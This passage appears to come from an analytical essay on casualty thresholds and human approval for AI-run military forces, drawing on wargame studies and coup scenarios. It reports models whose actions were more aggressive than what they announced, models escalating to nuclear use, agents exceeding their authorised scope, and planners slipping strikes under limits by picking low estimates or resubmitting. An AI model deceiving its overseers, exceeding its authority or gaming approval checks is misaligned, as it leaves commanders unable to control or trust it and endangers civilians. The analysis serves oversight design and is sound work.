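| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

The last two columns cover dual-use and civilian strikes only. Across the three models, the average rose from 16.5 casualties per strike in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Since each target has a fixed casualty figure, the models must have moved to more crowded targets as the crisis went on, for example from bridges to railway stations. The region made little difference to how often the models chose civilian targets. The model mattered more, so Drinkall argues that an army that buys a model is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept.

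The experiment has serious limits, and Drinkall lists most of them. Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to use them. No human officers played the same crisis, so nobody knows whether they would have done better. His casualty figures ignore the time of day, warnings and population density, and he offers them only for comparing models. Thirty runs per model is a small sample, and GPT-4o's number of civilian strikes was not statistically distinguishable from either of the other models'. The models were ordinary commercial ones and are now old.

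With a cutoff of 10, every strike on a purely civilian target would have gone to a general, because the lowest value for such a target is 64. Rumsfeld's limit of 30 would also have caught them all. But the models could have bombed bridges, telecom hubs and power stations without approval, and dual-use strikes were far more common than civilian ones. A strike on the weapons factory would never reach the general because the factory has no assigned value, just as the danger at Hawija never appeared in the estimate. If a database listed the refugee camp as a command bunker, its value would fall from 86 to nothing. Because the models chose more harmful targets late in the crisis, requests to the general would peak when he had the least time to review them.

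The results are much more reassuring when models are asked directly for something illegal. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment from the same year in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado sent eight models 322 requests for help with violations of the law of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the requests, and GPT-4o was among the best, at over 98%. Yet GPT-4o chose a civilian target in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. The two tests differ in many ways, but a plausible reason for the gap is that nobody in the simulations asked for anything illegal. The model was managing a war, and a hospital was one of its options. A planner in an AI-run force would be in a similar position.

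*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises several other wargames. Rivera and colleagues, whose set-up Drinkall adapted, found that most models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern. Lamparth and colleagues ran a wargame between the United States and China that, unlike Drinkall's, included human players, and found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

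In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Depending on the model, they used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of their games. None chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17% of its games without a deadline, but in every game with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story. The game also randomly replaced some choices with more extreme ones to imitate accidents.

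Payne also had each model announce an intention every turn and then choose its action separately. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. Once nuclear weapons were involved, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Payne's game includes bluffing, and a planner that reports to its own commanders has a different task. Still, the result is a reason not to approve a description of a strike and let the software fill in the details. The approval should cover a specific weapon, aimpoint and time, and the drone should be unable to fire anything else.

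The most useful of these results for a casualty limit may be the one about consistency. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked every version five times with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers. On questions about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for one model to 23% for another. These were policy questions, and nobody has published the same test for casualty estimates. If those estimates vary as much from one attempt to the next, a planner can get a lower number by asking again.

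### Three hundred strikes under the limit

Two invented sums show how a force could obey its cutoff value perfectly and still take the decision away from the humans.

In the first case, the cutoff is 10 civilian deaths, and over ten days the AI systems carry out 300 strikes, each with an accurate estimate of 8. The expected toll is 300 × 8 = 2,400 civilian deaths, and no general has approved or heard about any of the strikes.

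Each strike might be lawful on its own, if its target is important enough. But no human has decided that this campaign is worth 2,400 civilian lives. The minister who set the cutoff decided only that one strike may risk ten deaths without a referral. Human forces have the same gap, as the fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders showed, but a person has to plan, approve and fly each strike, which slows the rise in deaths. Software removes that delay. The political scientist Neta Crawford, whose work Devitt discusses, uses the term systemic collateral damage for harm that follows from rules and procedures, which armies tend to treat as a series of accidents.

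### The lowest of five estimates

In the second calculation, the planning software has five ways to attack the same target, with different weapons, angles or times. Each would actually kill 12 people, so a general should decide. The software's estimates of the deaths from each option are right on average, with a standard error of 3. The software picks the option with the lowest estimate, as any sensible planner would.

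The lowest of five independent, normally distributed estimates falls on average 1.16 standard errors below the truth:

12 − 1.16 × 3 ≈ 8.5

So the chosen option typically has an estimate of about 8.5, under the cutoff. A single estimate would be 10 or lower about 25% of the time, but the lowest of five would be about 77% of the time, and the lowest of twenty more than 99% of the time. This happens even when the planner is honest and no single estimate is biased, because the option that looks best is often the one with the largest underestimate. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

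Human staff do this too, as they did before the 2003 invasion of Iraq and at Hawija. But they can try only a few versions of a plan before the target leaves, while software can try thousands.

The size of the effect depends on where the errors come from. If all five options share one mistake, such as a wrong figure for how many people live in the district, choosing between them adds little bias, though the shared mistake remains. The effect is also harmless when the options' actual death tolls differ a lot. If one would kill 3 people and the others 12, the planner will nearly always pick the right one, so comparing options is still worthwhile.

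### An estimator that the planner does not control

The direct remedy for the second sum is to have a separate system estimate the deaths again after the planner has chosen a strike. Its errors are unrelated to the planner's choice, so its estimate averages 12, but it will still come out at 10 or lower a quarter of the time. A cautious army could instead refer anything above 7 to a general. Only about 5% of these strikes would then go unreferred, but so many others would be referred that the general would also see about 63% of strikes that would really kill 8 people, which do not need a general's review.

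The rule must also cover resubmission after a rejection. If the planner can submit its five options one after another until one passes the second estimator, the chance that a strike gets through rises back to 77%. So the estimator has to keep a record of earlier attempts on the same target, and a strike that has already been rejected once should go to a human, whatever the next estimate is.

An independent second estimator is expensive, because it needs its own imagery and population data, and probably a different developer. Two programs that read the same database would both have listed the school in Minab as a naval base, much as the Dutch approval at Hawija inherited American mistakes. Both could also be poor at finding civilians, which Devitt says happens when developers spend most of their time teaching software to recognise military targets and little on protected buildings. *Military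 AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the related example of a model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. The staff who run the second estimator should also report to someone who gains nothing from a high number of strikes.

### Running totals and counts of the dead

A cumulative limit deals with the first sum. Suppose the force must also stop and ask when the estimates for one day add up to more than 100. At 8 deaths a strike, the thirteenth strike takes the total to 104, so the general hears about the campaign on its first morning and can ask what the first twelve strikes achieved. The running total also removes any advantage in splitting one strike with an estimate of 16 into two strikes of 8.

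Schmitt worried that officers might read Israel's short-lived daily limit as a quota. Software would not do this out of a sense of entitlement, but its developers could produce the same behaviour by rewarding it for targets destroyed. A harder objection is that the law judges each attack separately, so a cumulative limit will sometimes hold up a plainly lawful strike. A government may reasonably accept this, as governments already did with a cutoff of zero. But it needs a fast way to rule on such strikes, or the delay will endanger soldiers who are waiting for support.

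Neither remedy works if the estimates are wrong in general, and only a comparison with actual deaths can show that. In the second sum, the strikes that got through would have had an average estimate of just under 8 deaths, against an actual average of 12. If the toll of individual strikes has a standard deviation of 6, the average over 36 strikes has a standard error of 6 ÷ √36 = 1, so a gap of about four deaths would be clear after a few dozen strikes.

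The hard part is counting the deaths, which the American military neglected for years. An AI-run force might be worse at it, since it would have fewer soldiers on the ground for local people to approach. One way to make armies count is to make the machines' freedom depend on it. If nobody had checked the predictions against deaths in a district for a month, the cutoff there would fall to zero. Commanders who want quick strikes would then have a reason to pay for investigators.

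### Self-defence and changes to the threshold

Arkin's argument that a robot can hold its fire even if it is destroyed also applies to a whole force, so machines need no self-defence exemption to protect themselves. The exemption still makes sense for machines protecting people, but Americans stretched that version of it in Syria. A tighter rule would let only the threatened unit, not the planning software, declare the emergency. It would limit the exemption to attackers who are already firing or within range, and send every such strike to a higher headquarters for review the same day. Missile defences would need a standing exception, because a rocket that lands in twenty seconds leaves no time to consult a general.

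The threshold is the easiest part of the system to change, and it was raised during the wars in Iraq and Gaza. In an AI-run force, changing one setting could raise it for every drone at once. Field commanders should therefore be able to lower the threshold but not raise it. Raising it could require approval from the defence minister and a second official, with notice to the legislature within a few days. Some of the past increases were made for good reasons, so the procedure has to be quick enough to use in a war.

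The limit also has to be enforced outside the software it restricts. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had gone beyond the scope their developers had authorised. A separate device that blocks weapon release without a valid approval, whatever the planner requests, is therefore a stronger safeguard than an instruction to the planner not to exceed 10.

### Whether the general is really deciding

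Suppose all of this works and the right strikes reach a human. If the force proposes 5,000 strikes a day and 4% exceed the cutoff, officers must review 200 a day. At an hour each, that is full-time work for 20 officers on ten-hour shifts, plus supporting lawyers and analysts. If the force doubles in size, the country must find another 20 officers, spend less time on each request, or raise the cutoff. Raising the cutoff is the easiest of these in the short term, and armies under pressure have repeatedly done it. I expect the cutoff to drift towards whatever level the staff can handle, which is probably the strongest practical argument against relying on tiers alone.

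*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American policy group ARI, proposes that Congress require a person to take at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force, so that operators don't approve strikes without thinking. The rule would exempt time-critical defensive systems, and operational commanders could waive it. Five seconds may stop a reflexive click, but it is far too short to check an identification, and at that pace one officer could approve all 5,000 strikes in about seven hours. The commanders who could waive the rule also have the most to gain from speed.

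Having time to review a strike is not enough if everything the general reads comes from the system that recommended it. People tend to accept automated suggestions and disregard evidence against them. Drinkall expects this automation bias to be worse under the stress and time pressure of war, and he adds that language models are good at producing fluent justifications. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 described an expanded nuclear campaign as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". A general who reads a summary in that style may never ask what it leaves out. By Devitt's test, he isn't informed enough to be responsible for the decision, even if he is the official approver.

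So the approver needs independent reasons to doubt a strike request. An AI-run force could have a separate system act as a red team, as the American civilian harm teams sometimes did, with its own data and instructions to find the best reason not to fire. The force could also send the general invented requests with a planted error, such as a school listed as a barracks, and record how often he approves them. Airport security staff are tested this way. A general who approves every invented strike on a school is not exercising control, and his superiors would at least find out before he approved a strike on a real school.

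### Orders that kill nobody

Casualty tiers were a response to bombing, and they don't cover uses of force that hurt no one. Suppose a president who has lost an election orders the AI-run military to block the roads around parliament, jam the capital's phone network and keep the members inside. No weapon is fired, so the casualty estimate is zero. Because that is below the cutoff of 10, the military may carry out the order without anyone else's approval.

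Soldiers in a human army might refuse orders. Forethought gives the example of South Korea in 2024, when several commanders did so during a constitutional crisis and probably prevented something much worse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), argue that AI could remove this protection, because a leader who replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him no longer needs thousands of people to go along with a coup. They also warn that developers could build in secret loyalties, and that a small group could gain exclusive access to the most capable systems. Aligning an AI to do what its user wants does not help when the user is staging the coup.

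Approval tiers are nearly useless here, because they send decisions up the chain of command and the danger is at the top. A rule that covers this case has to depend on the type of act and give someone outside the chain of command a share of the authority. Nuclear weapons already have a rule based on the type of act. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of any decision to use them, and that commitment doesn't depend on a casualty estimate. A nuclear test over empty ocean might kill nobody, but no government would leave it to software. A similar rule for an AI-run force could cover any operation inside the country, any action against a legislature, a court or an election, any move against other units of the same armed forces, and any change to the thresholds or the logs.

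Forethought suggests several ways to enforce such a list. Weapons could stop working outside a set area (geofencing). Some orders could need approval from several parties. The law could cap the amount of autonomous force that one person may command. If the cap is 200 drones, a force of 10,000 needs 50 commanders, and a president who wants to surround parliament with it has to persuade a good number of them, which restores part of what made coups difficult. Forethought also wants the government to log its use of AI, and software to flag suspicious behaviour to a court or a congressional committee. The companies that make the models often can't do this monitoring, because military contracts forbid them to keep any data.

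In the United States these safeguards would have to be laws, because an administration can withdraw the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons at any time. Forethought proposes putting them in the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass anyway. A geofence that protects the capital from its own army could hamper its defence against an invader, and a second keyholder is one more person whom an enemy can kill. To reduce these risks, the legislature could unlock the weapons in advance for a named area and a fixed period. None of this would stop a leader who controls the engineers as well as the drones, because the engineers could replace the software.

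The other possibility is that the machine refuses an order. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, ask whether a military AI should reject orders that are manifestly unlawful or that break the rules of engagement. *Autonomous refusal in lethal weapons* reports that many people like the idea, and that Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’* argues against allowing refusal, because a weapon that can refuse an unlawful order may also refuse a lawful one, and commanders need weapons that behave predictably.

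The objection is strong for ordinary strikes, where approval tiers work better than refusal because a machine can refer a doubtful order to a human and wait. In the parliament blockade, there is nobody suitable to refer the order to, so refusal is more valuable. It also has fewer drawbacks, since the list of forbidden acts is short and commanders can learn it beforehand.

Developers have written similar rules for civilian products. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, tells the model to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But according to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, the constitution does not govern the models the company supplies to the Pentagon. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought publicly over which legal, safety and ethical limits the military had to accept, according to Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic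 Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026). Putting such a rule in a contract between a company and a ministry would be a weak safeguard anyway, because the ministry can buy from someone else.

Forethought admits that the line is hard to draw. Troops who surround a parliament may be there to protect it from a mob, and software given only the order and the map cannot tell the difference. If the software has to judge the president's motives, it will either refuse legitimate orders or obey illegitimate ones. It is easier to have it check for a valid authorisation from the speaker of the parliament and do nothing without one.
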